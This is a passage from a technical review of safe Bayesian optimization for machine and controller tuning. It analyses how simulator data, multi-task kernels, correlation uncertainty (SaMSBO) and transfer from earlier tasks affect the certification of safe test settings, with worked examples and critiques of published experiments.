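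The actual algorithm does not check such a bound, so it reduces the number of physical tests but does not enforce safety. The same is true of the method by Song and colleagues. Their proof bounds regret, so a crash counts only as one evaluation with a low score.

A guarantee of improvement is closer to safety but still a different property. *Simulation-Aided Policy Tuning for Black-Box Robot Learning* (He, von Rohr et al., 2024) also uses a simulator as a second source, and tunes a real robot arm with the help of an imperfect one. The method guarantees with high probability that each policy update improves the objective. If the objective is also the safety measure, as on the drone, this protects against updating to a worse policy. But the guarantee applies only to updates, so it does not limit a separate constraint q during individual trials.

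Simulated runs don't have to satisfy the safety constraint, and a simulated failure can save physical tests. With τ = 0.5, an expected error of zero and β = 2, a simulated q of −1.2 gives an upper bound of −0.2 for q on the machine. An algorithm such as GoOSE, which uses physical tests to find out whether a promising setting is safe, would drop that setting without testing it physically.

The 2025 paper *Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Tuning of Torque-Level Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* uses a digital twin, a simulation of one particular robot arm, because the tuning can run into joint limits and overload actuators, which would be dangerous on the real arm. Over 100 random joint configurations, the twin's mass matrix differed from the robot's by an average of 2·10⁻⁵. However, the twin leaves out friction, backlash and communication delays, because the robot had no external sensors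 to measure them. Delays can make a stable controller unstable, so close agreement on the properties the engineers could check is little evidence of where the safety limit lies.

This is a general weakness of simulated failures as evidence. They show how s behaves beyond the safety limit, but the simulator's error e can be measured only in physical tests, and a safe search runs those only at settings it has already certified as safe. The data on e therefore come from the region where the machine works well.

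### From simulation to a test track

In *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, Zhao, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2025) used the approach to tune six parameters of the steering controller in a self-driving Volkswagen Golf GTI. The car drove around an oval track on a path planned close to the limit of tyre grip. Their model multiplies the simulated cost by a factor fitted to the data, then adds an error term with its own GP. The factor can correct for a simulator that consistently exaggerates differences between settings.

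Zhao and colleagues' algorithm first ran 80 simulations, 40 to map the cost over the whole domain and 40 to look for good settings, and then used only road tests. They chose this order because car makers already develop controllers in two stages, and going back to simulation during road tests would disrupt that process. As a result, the algorithm cannot run new simulations when the car behaves unexpectedly.

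The first road test, chosen from simulated data alone, had a cost of 0.258. Manual tuning had reached 0.351, and the best setting from simulation scored 0.282 on the road. None of the next 16 road tests improved on the first, and five of them, the 4th, 5th, 7th, 10th and 11th, did not complete the lap. The researchers could not have known at the time that the search had already found its best controller.

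The method therefore reduces the number of road tests but does not enforce safety, and Zhao and colleagues say they plan to explore safe Bayesian optimization because of these failures. They compared their method with Bayesian optimization without simulated data only in simulation, where they altered the vehicle model to imitate an inaccurate simulator. Even with a 10 percent error in a tyre parameter, the simulated data sped up the search, but less than with smaller errors.

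The failures show that a penalty does little to prevent unsafe tests. Zhao and colleagues recorded a cost of 1 for each incomplete lap, nearly four times the best cost, yet the search twice produced two failures in a row. A penalty raises the predicted cost near the failed setting, but a six-dimensional space has many other regions where a test can fail.

It also doesn't show how far a setting is from failure. In the simulations, a run failed when the car strayed more than three metres from its path. A natural constraint function would be three metres minus the largest deviation during the lap. A lap with a deviation of 2.8 metres would produce a small q, indicating that neighbouring settings might fail. The cost function averages the lateral error over the whole lap, so it could fail to reflect such a deviation.

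### Choosing between sources inside a safe set

In principle, the two ideas are easy to combine. The algorithm could still maximize expected information per unit of effort, simulating any setting but physically testing only those in the safe set. The calculation of where the optimum might lie would also need to change, so that the algorithm doesn't spend effort locating an optimum it could never be allowed to test. The safety of the physical tests would then depend on the bounds for q, and hence on the assumed size and smoothness of the simulator's error.

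*Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2023) comes close to this combination. Its safety requirement applies only to the main task, so the supplementary simulations may violate the limit. But the method runs a fixed 15 simulated evaluations for each evaluation of the main task, without weighing the information from each source against the effort of obtaining it. It was demonstrated on a simulated laser synchronization system rather than a physical one.

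Hardware studies have rarely combined safe exploration with multi-fidelity methods. Of the 110 hardware studies classified by Stenger and colleagues, 16 use safe exploration, four use multi-fidelity methods (including the cart-pole and robot-arm experiments), and none uses both.

Recent constrained methods do not necessarily fill this gap. *A Constrained Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization Method* (2025) fits GPs to the constraints as well as the objective at every level of fidelity, which a safe method would also need. *Reduced-Space Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization of Process Simulation Models* (2026) divides limited computation between a low-fidelity and a high-fidelity simulator, subject to constraints on the design. In both, even the high-fidelity evaluations are simulations, so a violation during the search harms no equipment. To use either method on a real machine, an engineer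 would still have to add a rule for which settings it may test.

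## Safety when the agreement between simulator and system is unknown

Once simulations count towards the safe set, the search needs a measure of how accurately the simulator predicts the machine's behaviour. For the cart-pole, Marco and colleagues assumed values for the simulator's average error and standard deviation. An engineer can rarely do this with confidence for a new machine, so the search has to estimate the simulator's accuracy as it runs, using physical tests that must already be safe.

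### The multi-task kernel

Write q₁(x) for the constraint on the machine and q₂(x) for its simulated value. The multi-task kernel, which Swersky, Snoek and Adams brought into Bayesian optimization in 2013, treats the machine and the simulator as two tasks. It sets the covariance between task i at setting x and task j at setting x′ to

Σᵢⱼ · k(x, x′)

Here k is an ordinary input kernel, such as the squared-exponential, and Σ is the task-correlation matrix. With one simulator and equal variances, Σ has ones on its diagonal and the task correlation ρ in both off-diagonal entries. If ρ is 0, the model splits into two separate GPs and the simulations have no effect on the predictions for the machine. Each further simulator adds a row and a column to Σ.

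An equivalent form makes the role of ρ easier to see:

q₁(x) = ρ·q₂(x) + √(1 − ρ²)·h(x)

The function h is a second GP, independent of q₂, with the same kernel k. So ρ sets both how much of the simulated safety margin the model carries over to the machine and how large the error variance is. The simulator-plus-error kernel of Marco and colleagues carries over the whole margin and sets the error variance separately.

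The multi-task kernel also assumes that the error h varies as smoothly as q and that ρ has the same value everywhere. The second assumption fails if the simulator is accurate in stable operation but poor near instability, the region that matters most for safety.

### What a wrong correlation does

Suppose an engineer has simulated every setting without noise and has made no physical test near x. The simulated value of q at x is 1.5, the kernel variance is 1 and β is 2. The model predicts 1.5ρ for the machine, with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²), and the algorithm may test x when

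1.5ρ − 2√(1 − ρ²) ≥ 0

This is the inequality from the first worked example, with the task correlation in place of the correlation between two settings, so the answer is again ρ ≥ 0.8. A simulation at x counts as much as a physical test at another setting whose correlation with x is ρ.

| Assumed ρ | Predicted q | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Stated probability of a violation | Smallest simulated q that passes |
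|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 | −0.98 | 19% | 3.46 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 2.3% | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.1% | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | 1.43 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.0003% | 0.66 |

If the engineer assumes a correlation of 0.9 and the true value is 0.5, the algorithm tests x at a calculated risk of 0.1 percent when the real risk is 19 percent. The risk is similarly understated across all the settings that pass on simulated data alone. The model predicts that about 0.5 percent of them are unsafe, but about 20 percent are.

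Physical tests elsewhere don't remove this error. Let a be the assumed correlation and ρ the true one, and let v(x) be the variance that a GP without any simulator would give x after the same noise-free physical tests. The multi-task model states an error variance of (1 − a²)·v(x). Averaged over machines and simulators with the true correlation, the mean squared error is

(1 + a² − 2aρ)·v(x)

With an assumed correlation of a = 0.9 and a true correlation of ρ = 0.5, the model's predicted error variance is 0.19·v(x) and the actual variance is 0.91·v(x), so the errors are about 2.2 times as large as predicted. The lower bound for q then fails at 18 percent of settings instead of 2.3 percent. The formula also shows that the simulator improves the predictions only if the true correlation is more than half the assumed one.

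### The opposite errors

If the assumed correlation is below the true one, the formula gives a real error smaller than the stated one, so the intervals are too wide and the search is slower than necessary. At a = 0, however, both expressions equal v(x), so an engineer who ignores a good simulator gets probabilities that are right on average.

Violation probabilities computed without the simulator are only right on average. Suppose a physical test gives 1.5, and a neighbouring setting has a correlation of 0.8 with the tested one. Without the simulator, the neighbour has a violation probability of 2.3 percent and just passes. Now suppose the true task correlation is 0.9, and the simulator gives 1.5 at the tested setting but −0.5 at the neighbour. An engineer who used the simulator correctly would put the risk at 90 percent. An engineer who ignores the simulator misses this warning. Such cases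 are rare, though, and unusually safe cases offset them, so the overall violation rate stays at 2.3 percent.

Trusting a simulator that wrongly predicts failure mostly wastes time. With an assumed correlation of 0.9, a simulated q of −1.5 gives an upper bound of −0.48 on the machine's q, so an algorithm such as GoOSE would drop the setting. If the true correlation is 0.5, the setting has a 19 percent chance of being safe, and the search could have dropped the optimum in the same way.

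The exception is the same as for the prior mean, because a false alarm at a setting the machine does test makes its neighbours look safer. In this example, the correlation between simulator and system is again 0.9, and a physical test gives 1.5. A neighbour whose correlation with the tested setting is 0.8 has a simulated q of 0. If the simulator also gives 0 at the tested setting, the neighbour's lower bound is 0.68. If the simulator gives −1 there, the bound rises to 1.40.

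### Estimating the correlation from a few tests

The first physical test gives no information about the lengthscale but some about the task correlation. If the simulator and the machine both give 1.5 at the seed, the data favour a correlation of 0.9 over 0.5 by 2.7 to 1. If the simulator gives 1.5 and the machine gives 0.5, the data favour 0.5 over 0.9 by 3.2 to 1. Either way, the evidence is far too weak to justify a step whose real risk is 0.1 percent or 19 percent, depending on the correlation.

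A few more tests help less than one might hope. Hvarfner, Daulton and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, studied ordinary optimization without a safety constraint. For a true correlation ρ and N settings that both tasks have tried, they put the variance of the best estimate at no less than

(1 − ρ²)² / (N(1 + ρ²))

With eight shared settings and a true correlation of 0.5, the standard error is at least 0.24, so an estimate of 0.8 would not be unusual. They also argue that a GP learns less than this formula allows when the settings lie close together, because neighbouring results largely repeat each other, at least when noise hides the small differences between them. Safe searches collect this kind of data, in a small region around the seed.

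Their experiments suggest that the problem is worse than the formula implies. They fitted the multi-task model to five points from a one-dimensional target function and four from each of two source functions, both with a true correlation of 0.8 to the target. In the run they show as representative, the best fit estimated the correlation as +1.00 for one source and −0.95 for the other. Over 25 repetitions, the estimates often had the wrong sign or were at the extremes.

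Either estimate is a nuisance for an optimizer but a much more serious problem for a safe set. An estimated correlation of 1 leaves no error in the prediction, so every setting with a simulated q of 0 or more passes. If the true correlation is 0.8, about one in five of those settings is unsafe. An estimate of −0.95 is worse, because the model then predicts safety from a simulated failure. A setting with a simulated q of −1.5 gets a predicted value of 1.43 and a lower bound of 0.80, although its true probability of a violation is 98 percent.

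Hvarfner and colleagues recommend three precautions, and each needs a second look when the function in question is a safety constraint.

They rule out negative correlations, arguing that nobody would knowingly include a source that predicts the opposite of the truth. This prevents the last example but not overconfidence. When they added a source unrelated to the target, the correlation estimates under this restriction clustered near 0 and near +1, and an estimate near +1 means treating a useless simulator as a perfect one.

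They also test the target at settings where source data already exist. With eight target points, none of them at a source setting, the average estimate of a true correlation of 0.8 was 0.11 on one test function and 0.15 on another, and in seven of ten runs on each function at least one estimate had the wrong sign. With all eight at source settings, the averages rose to 0.62 and 0.49, and the runs with a wrong sign fell to one in ten and three in ten, respectively. Testing at source settings did not reliably improve the optimization, because repeating settings covers less of the domain. This drawback is largely absent with a simulator, because an engineer can simulate every physically tested setting afterwards without using up a physical test.

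The remaining precaution is to fit a separate mean and scale for each task, so that a constant offset between simulator and machine doesn't distort the correlation. This can be unsafe for q, because a safe search measures only safe settings. A mean fitted to those measurements will lie above the safety limit, possibly well above it, so the model may certify settings that have been tested neither on the machine nor in the simulator.

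### A confidence set of correlations

If a handful of tests cannot pin down ρ, the safe set should allow for every value that remains plausible. Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler built the algorithm SaMSBO on this idea in *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*. They start with a prior over whole correlation matrices and update it with the data. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw samples of Σ from its posterior, using a Markov chain Monte Carlo method.
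2. Choose a reference matrix Σ′ and a second matrix Σ″ that together enclose a share 1 − δ of the posterior.
3. Compute the GP with Σ′ and widen its confidence bounds so that they also hold for the other matrices in the set.
4. Physically test a promising setting from the resulting safe set, and run simulations anywhere.

Matrices have no natural order, so the method defines "enclose" using a distance between matrices, h(A, B), the largest eigenvalue of A⁻¹B. This is the largest factor by which any variance under B can exceed the same variance under A. The confidence set contains every Σ with h(Σ′, Σ) ≤ h(Σ′, Σ″).

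For correlations ρ′ and ρ″ between a machine and one simulator, h is the larger of (1 + ρ″)/(1 + ρ′) and (1 − ρ″)/(1 − ρ′). With ρ′ = 0.9 and ρ″ = 0.5, h is 5, and the set contains every correlation from 0.5 upwards.

The theorem then replaces the ordinary multiplier with

β̄ = γ · max β(Σ) + λ · 2‖y‖/s

- β(Σ) is the multiplier that would be valid if Σ were the true matrix, and the maximum runs over the confidence set. Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler write β for the square of this number.
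- γ² is at least h(Σ′, Σ″), so γ covers the possibility that the reference matrix understates the standard deviation.
- λ² is at least the largest h(Σ, Σ′) over the set. A footnote corrects an earlier formula for it.
- ‖y‖ is the length of the vector of all measurements, simulated ones included, and s is the noise standard deviation.

With probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − α), the true function stays within β̄ reference standard deviations of the posterior mean at every setting, where α is the failure probability already built into β(Σ). The posterior mean may come from any matrix in the set. If δ and α are both 5 percent, the bound is about 90 percent.

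The guarantee assumes that q is a draw from the GP, that the true Σ is a draw from the chosen prior, and that the lengthscale, kernel variance and noise level are correct. It also takes β(Σ) as given.

The prior over Σ matters more than usual here because a few tests do little to update it. SaMSBO uses a standard family, the Lewandowski-Kurowicka-Joe distribution, with one shape parameter η. With two tasks and only positive correlations, the prior probability of a correlation above 0.9 is 29 percent for η = 0.5, 10 percent for η = 1 and 1.5 percent for η = 2. An engineer who chooses a small η because they trust the simulator therefore also affects how soon the search will rely on it.

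### What the theorem owes to unknown lengthscales

The structure comes from *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021), in which Capone, Lederer and Hirche solve the same problem for the lengthscale. They compute a posterior over lengthscales and choose a short one, ℓ′, and a long one, ℓ″, that contain most of its probability between them. They use the standard deviation from the short one, multiplied by γ, where γ² is the ratio ℓ″/ℓ′, or the product of such ratios if there are several parameters. The scaled standard deviation covers every lengthscale between ℓ′ and ℓ″.

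Shorter lengthscales give larger standard deviations after this scaling, so the shortest one is always the right reference. Correlation matrices have no equivalent safe choice, which is why SaMSBO needs h. According to Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler, the two results can be combined to cover an unknown lengthscale as well.

The term 2‖y‖/s is also inherited. Changing the lengthscale or Σ changes the posterior mean as well as the standard deviation, and this term is a worst-case bound on the difference between the means.

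### The price of the worst case

That bound is very loose. For 20 measurements of size 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, ‖y‖ is 4.47 and the term is 89. Because h is never below 1 for two correlation matrices, the factor λ cannot reduce the term, but it can make it much larger. With a reference correlation of 0.5 and a confidence set reaching up to 0.9, λ is 2.24 and the term grows to 200. With a reference correlation of 0.9, the set reaches up to 1 and λ has no finite value.

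Simulated measurements also count towards ‖y‖. SaMSBO runs a fixed 15 simulations per physical test, so 20 physical tests give 320 measurements in total. For measurements of the same size and noise, the term is then at least 358. Adding simulations can therefore widen the bounds, although it is meant to narrow them.

If the prior mean of q lies at the safety limit and the posterior mean and standard deviation come from the same matrix, the theorem's lower bound is negative everywhere, whatever the data. No setting then qualifies as safe, even one that the machine has passed a hundred times, which is a more serious problem than slow exploration. The posterior mean at any setting is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weight vector w. Measurement noise contributes s²‖w‖² to the posterior variance σ²(x), so ‖w‖ is at most σ(x)/s and the mean is at most ‖y‖σ(x)/s. The theorem subtracts at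 least twice that amount from the mean, so the lower bound is negative.

SaMSBO avoids an empty safe set only because it models the cost rather than the margin q. Its safety limit is a cost of 30, so a prior mean of zero for the cost is equivalent to a prior mean of 30 for q. Even then, a setting that the engineer has tested many times counts as safe only if its cost is below about 10.

Capone and colleagues suggest computing the posterior mean for several plausible lengthscales and using the difference between the results in place of the worst case. An engineer can do the same with correlations. In the example with a simulated q of 1.5, the model predicts 1.35 for the machine if the correlation is 0.9 and 0.75 if it is 0.5. The gap of 0.6 is about 1.4 standard deviations of the model with correlation 0.9, far below the worst-case 89.

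Leaving the term out is riskier. Suppose the reference correlation is 0.9 and the lowest plausible one is 0.5, so that γ is 2.24, and β is still 2. The setting with a simulated q of 1.5 has a lower bound of −0.60, so the algorithm is not allowed to test it, and the widening works as intended. But a setting with a simulated q of 2.17 passes. If the true correlation is 0.5, which lies inside the confidence set, the probability of a violation at that setting is 11 percent. The wider standard deviation allows for a larger error around the predicted value, but the predicted value is still too high.

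In their experiments, Capone and colleagues set the scaling factor to 2 instead of using the theoretical multiplier, which they considered impractically large. They kept only the more cautious standard deviation. On data from a robot arm, with 850 training points, their intervals missed 8 percent of the test points, compared with 98 percent for a GP with fitted lengthscales and 76 percent for one that averaged over lengthscales. On Boston house prices, their intervals missed 19 percent with 50 training points and 35 percent with 450. The cautious standard deviation is clearly an improvement, but without the theoretical multiplier it doesn't guarantee a stated coverage probability.

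### The laser experiments

Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler tested SaMSBO on a model of the laser synchronization system at the European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility in Germany. The system is a chain of lasers, each with a controller with a proportional and an integral gain. SaMSBO tuned these gains to reduce the root-mean-square of the output, and the same quantity had to stay below 30.

A nominal model served as the real system. The simulators were two copies of it with random changes to the filters that describe vibration, temperature and other disturbances.

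The robustness test used a chain of two lasers and several sizes of disturbance. At the ±10 percent level, for example, values in the filter models could be up to 10 percent above or below nominal. For each size, the researchers ran the search 20 times with new random changes and averaged the best result so far across runs. The search needed more evaluations when the disturbances were larger, but it found the optimum at every level.

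The comparison with other methods used five lasers and ±10 percent. One baseline resembled SafeOpt but chose its tests by expected improvement, and the other, MoSaOpt, was a line-search method from the same group. SaMSBO found better settings than either, with fewer evaluations of the main task. Sampling from the posterior made each round take about twice as long to compute as in ordinary multi-task optimization, but this matters little when an evaluation takes long enough.

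These results are good evidence that simulated data can speed up a safe search when the simulator is a slightly altered copy of the system. They are much weaker evidence about safety, because the experiments left out the parts of the theorem that make it a guarantee. The researchers set λ to zero, arguing that the full bound protects all three tasks when only the main one needs protection. They fixed β at 4 in their notation, which gives a multiplier of two standard deviations before the widening by γ. They also adjusted the remaining hyperparameters until the search without simulators was safe. An engineer with a real machine could not do this without risking the violations the method is meant to prevent.

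The fixed multiplier is the same shortcut that Fiedler and colleagues tested in SafeOpt. SaMSBO also omits the λ term, so its safety argument lacks two separate parts.

The comparison also leaves out the most informative baseline, a multi-task search that fits a single correlation and treats it as correct. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the benefit comes from the confidence set and how much from having simulations. The published results report the best value found but not the number of violations. The altered copies also share the structure of the nominal model, so the tests give little evidence about a simulator that lacks an effect entirely, as the robot-arm twin lacked friction and delays.

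### Replacing the assumed multiplier

Lübsen and Eichler (2025), in *An Analysis of Safety Guarantees in Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, revisit the assumption that β(Σ) is already known. They derive it for several tasks, both when q is a draw from a GP and when it is a fixed function with a bounded RKHS norm, and improve the single-task multiplier for the GP case. Their figures show that with a highly correlated simulator, the safe set can contain the global optimum before the machine has operated anywhere near it. This is useful if the correlation is right, but overestimating the correlation also does the most damage in this situation.

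The new multipliers still depend on the kernel and its settings, apart from the correlation, being right. Work on single-task bounds, such as the new error bound for GPs with Gaussian noise in *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025), could tighten them further by lowering β(Σ) for each matrix, but the uncertainty about which matrix is right would remain.

This line of work still lacks hardware results. In 2024 the group planned to try SaMSBO on the real synchronization system at the European XFEL, but the 2025 study again used numerical comparisons. Simulated data made the search considerably more efficient in these comparisons, which covered two benchmark functions and a controller-tuning problem.

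## Data from earlier tasks and safe regions far from the starting point

An engineer can always rerun a simulator, but data from an earlier machine usually come as a file that nobody can add to. To get the matched settings that Hvarfner and colleagues recommend for estimating the correlation, the engineer therefore has to repeat old settings on the new machine, and each repeat is a physical test that explores nothing new. The safe seed is the repeat that adds least to the testing, because the engineer can pick it from the old settings.

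A fixed set of source data also leaves the same regions unmeasured throughout the new task. Hvarfner and colleagues show that even a perfectly correlated source gives an imperfect estimate if its data are rescaled by their own sample mean and standard deviation. With M source measurements, the relative error of the fitted correlation is about 1/√(2M), or 16 percent for 20 measurements and 3 percent for 500. Their calculation assumes that the measurements represent the whole function. If all 500 come from one corner of the domain, the sample mean and standard deviation describe only that corner.

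The old team may also have worked to a different safety limit. A looser limit helps because the data then include measurements from beyond the new limit, while a stricter one leaves the new boundary unexplored. The data are most dangerous when someone has deleted the failed runs. Suppose the old machine scored q = 1.5 at two settings 1.6 lengthscales apart, and we fit these results with a GP with zero mean, variance 1 and no noise. With β = 2, the GP's lower bound at the midpoint is 0.87. If the old machine crashed there and the log omits the crash, the GP gives high confidence that a setting that has already failed is safe.

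### Why a single-task search stays in its own region

Data from earlier tasks are most valuable in regions that tests on the new machine cannot reach. SafeOpt and GoOSE cannot reach a safe region that is separated from the starting point by an unsafe gap. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) gives a theorem on how far a GP's safe set can extend from its data.

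Take a GP with a constant prior mean m and a stationary kernel, one that depends only on the offset between two settings. Its variance ν is at most 1, and its value fades to zero with distance. Squared-exponential and Matérn kernels qualify, but a cosine kernel doesn't. The machine has run N tests with noise variance s², and the squared differences between the measurements and m add up to at most N. Now pick a setting x so far from every test that its kernel value with each of them is at most δ, with δ below s√(ν/N). The model's probability that x is safe is then at most

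Φ( (Nδ/s² + m) / √(ν − Nδ²/s²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Li and colleagues use a zero mean and a threshold T, which is the same statement with m = −T.

The proof bounds how far N weak correlations can move the posterior. The vector c(x) has N entries, each at most δ, and multiplying a vector by (K + s²I)⁻¹ increases its length by at most a factor of 1/s². The data can therefore raise the mean by at most Nδ/s² and lower the variance by at most Nδ²/s². As x moves away from the data, both corrections vanish and the probability returns to Φ(m/√ν), its value before any test. A setting needs a probability of at least Φ(β) to enter the safe set. If the prior mean is at least β√ν, every setting passes from the start. Otherwise, there is a distance beyond which no setting passes. The argument doesn't depend on the rule for choosing tests,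 so it holds for any rule.

In their one-dimensional example, Li and colleagues use ten measurements with noise variance 0.01, a zero prior mean, β = 2 and a Matérn kernel with a fitted lengthscale of 0.126. No setting more than 0.56 from the data can pass the safety test, and the second safe region is more than 0.7 away.

The bound allows 4.5 lengthscales, far more than the 0.67 lengthscales that a single noise-free measurement reached in the first worked example. It also loosens as tests accumulate. With the same lengthscale, the cutoff is 0.68 for 60 tests and 0.72 for 100, at which point the theorem alone may no longer rule out reaching the second region. Li and colleagues note that the regions a GP explores are smaller than the bound suggests. Without other information, an expert would have to supply a safe seed in every region worth searching.

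### A joint model of the old task and the new one

A joint model can use measurements from earlier tasks to identify safe settings far from any test of the new machine. If an old measurement lies near such a setting, the model can use it because it correlates the earlier task with the new machine. The theorem's limit on distance still applies to the old and new data together, so the model can't establish that settings far from both are safe.

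Li and colleagues mainly use the model that Marco and colleagues used for the cart-pole, q(x) = q_s(x) + e(x), with the old machine in place of the simulator. They compute the safe set from the posterior for q given both the old and new measurements. They also tried a more flexible kernel, the linear model of coregionalization, which adds two multi-task kernels and fits the weights of each.

The method is designed for active learning, which collects data to fit an accurate model of f over the whole safe region, while Bayesian optimization looks only for the best setting. In each round, it tests the safe setting with the largest total entropy of f and q, which for GPs means the largest product of their posterior variances. An optimizer could use the same safe set and replace only this selection rule. It would benefit from a distant region only if a better setting lay there, whereas an active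 learner has to cover every region it can reach.

The joint model is slow on large datasets because each fit factorizes the full covariance matrix many times, and the computing time grows with (M + N)³ for M old and N new measurements. Li and colleagues fit the source kernel and source noise to the old data alone and then freeze them. They factorize the source block of the matrix once, and later rounds compute only the blocks that involve new measurements. This reduces the time per factorization to the order of M²N + MN² + N³. On their largest problem, the last fit of the hyperparameters took 18.5 seconds, compared with 503 for the same model without precomputation, 10.5 for a GP without source data, and 4,358 for the coregionalization model.

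Freezing the source kernel affects safety because new tests can no longer correct a lengthscale that is too long near the safety limit.

The error e(x) remains adjustable, and the method's entire model of how the machines are related depends on it. SaMSBO, the algorithm from *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, widens its bounds to cover a range of plausible relations. Li and colleagues rejected a Bayesian treatment as too slow, so they compute the safe set as if the fitted relation were correct. Their main model also always gives q_s a weight of one, so it cannot exclude a useless source. They acknowledge that a kernel may perform poorly on unrelated tasks if it does not include the single-task model as a special case.

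Theory for ordinary optimization supports working with the difference between tasks. *Provable Accelerated Bayesian Optimization with Knowledge Transfer* (2025) proves that regret over T trials with M fixed source measurements is at most of order √(T(T/M + γ)), up to logarithmic factors, where γ is the information gain for the difference function. If M is much larger than T and the difference is simple, this improves on what optimization without the source data can guarantee. But the result only bounds regret, and a safety proof would also need a limit on how large the difference can be at settings where it hasn't been measured.

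### Regions found and unsafe tests

Li and colleagues compared their method against safe active learning without source data and against the meta-learned prior of Rothfuss and colleagues, fitted to the same single source. All methods used β = 2 and applied the limit to the noisy measurement, as a machine's emergency stop would, so the bounds also include the noise.

| Problem | Inputs | Old measurements | Initial safe tests | Further tests |
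|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP samples, 1-D | 1 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| GP samples, 2-D | 2 | 250 | 20 | 100 |
| Branin function | 2 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Hartmann function | 3 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Engine prototype | 2 | 500 | 20 | 100 |
| Two related engines | 13 | 500 | 20 | 200 |

The first three problems have several separate safe regions, and the researchers counted a region as found once a test landed in it. On the one-dimensional GP samples, the main method found 1.79 regions on average and the method without source data found 1. On the two-dimensional samples, the averages were 2.77 and 1.29. An average of 1.29 is compatible with the theorem, since some gaps may have been narrow enough to cross. On the Branin function, the main method found both regions in every run, and the method without source data never left the first.

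The meta-learned prior averaged 1.22, 1.07 and 1 on these problems. It learns kernel settings from the old data but doesn't keep the old measurements, so it provides no evidence about any particular distant point. Li and colleagues also point out that meta-learning normally uses many source tasks.

Model error was lower with transfer on all three problems, partly because the test points covered the whole safe area, including regions the other methods never entered. On the Hartmann function and the engine prototype, the method without source data eventually covered the safe area too, but needed more tests. On the two related engines, transfer enlarged the safe set much faster, but the final emissions model was about as accurate as without it. More source data helped up to a point, and on the Branin function the benefit levelled off at about 100 measurements.

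The next table gives the share of tests that broke the safety limit, not counting the initial ones.

| Problem | Transfer, precomputed | Transfer, full fit | Transfer, coregionalization | Meta-learned prior | No source data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP samples, 1-D | 1.4% | 2.1% | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| GP samples, 2-D | 2.6% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| Branin function | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
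| Hartmann function | 2.8% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 16.0% | 3.4% |
| Two related engines | 6.4% | 5.3% | 9.0% | 23.5% | 4.6% |

On the engine prototype, every test was safe. Li and colleagues call the ratios a sanity check and conclude that transfer is about as safe as the method without source data. That is fair as an average, but the results differ between problems. Transfer was safer on the two-dimensional samples and slightly safer on the Hartmann function. On the one-dimensional samples, its share of unsafe tests was almost three times as high as without source data. On the two engines, 6.4 percent of its tests were unsafe, compared with 4.6 percent without source data, a gap several times the reported standard errors.

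If the model is correct, no test should have a risk above 2.3 percent, so the average should be lower. Both the precomputed method and the one without source data exceeded 2.3 percent on the same three problems. A likely cause is that the hyperparameters were fitted to too little data. Li and colleagues suspect overfitting in the coregionalization model, which has the most hyperparameters. On the two engines, that model was overconfident about safety until its second refit, after 100 tests.

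The prototype engine problem provides weaker evidence than the 13-input one. Li and colleagues simulated the prototype with the mean prediction of a multi-task GP fitted to both data sets, so the old and new tasks were related in the way the method assumes. This makes a perfect safety record less surprising. The 13-input problem, the most realistic of the six, replays real recordings from two different engines. On this problem, transfer led to more unsafe tests than the method without source data.

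### The first test in a distant region

An average over 50 to 200 tests can hide the few that matter most, which are the first ones in a distant region. No test of the new machine lies nearby when the search gets there, so the error e(x) still has its prior distribution. The prediction for the new machine is therefore the old value, with a standard deviation equal to the fitted size of the error, τ. All the evidence about τ comes from tests around the seed.

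The search also tends to move to the distant region early, because uncertainty there is still at its maximum, while tests near the seed have already reduced it. A rule that picks the most uncertain safe setting, as Li and colleagues' does, will favour the distant region as soon as the old data certify it as safe. SafeOpt would behave similarly if the region looked promising for f.

For example, a machine with one speed setting between 0 and 1 might vibrate dangerously near its resonant frequency. On the old machine, speeds between 0.45 and 0.60 were unsafe. Well away from this band q was 1.5, and at its edges q changed by 1 for every 0.1 of speed. The new machine has a stiffer frame, which raises the resonant frequency and moves the unsafe band up by 0.10, to between 0.55 and 0.70.

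The safe seed is at 0.2. Both machines give 1.5 around it, so the measured error is zero and the fitted τ is small, say 0.2. Above the band, with β = 2, the model certifies every speed where the old q was at least 0.4, which is every speed from 0.64 upwards. Speeds between 0.64 and 0.70, a sixth of the certified stretch, are unsafe on the new machine. At 0.64, the true q is −0.6, and the model's probability of a violation is 2.3 percent.

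More tests on the seed's side would not reveal the danger. At a speed of 0.40, the old machine was close to its limit, with q = 0.5, but the new one still has q = 1.5. This makes the new machine look safer than the old one, and if the error has a long lengthscale, the model also raises its predictions across the gap. A first test at 0.85 would not reveal the shift either. The result would match the old data, and the narrower bounds around it would extend the certified stretch slightly towards the unsafe band.

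As in the first worked example, a bound on the RKHS norm could rule out this machine only by assumption, and no measurement near the seed could show the bound was wrong.

Li and colleagues do include boundaries that move between tasks in their experiments. On the Branin function, for example, random source parameters shift and distort the function, and its normalized values determine which settings are safe. But the three problems with separate regions were favourable in other ways. They kept only pairs of tasks in which the target had at least two separate safe regions, each overlapping a safe area of the source. For at least two regions, the overlap had to exceed 5 percent of the whole space. On the GP samples, the initial tests came from the largest safe region that both tasks shared.

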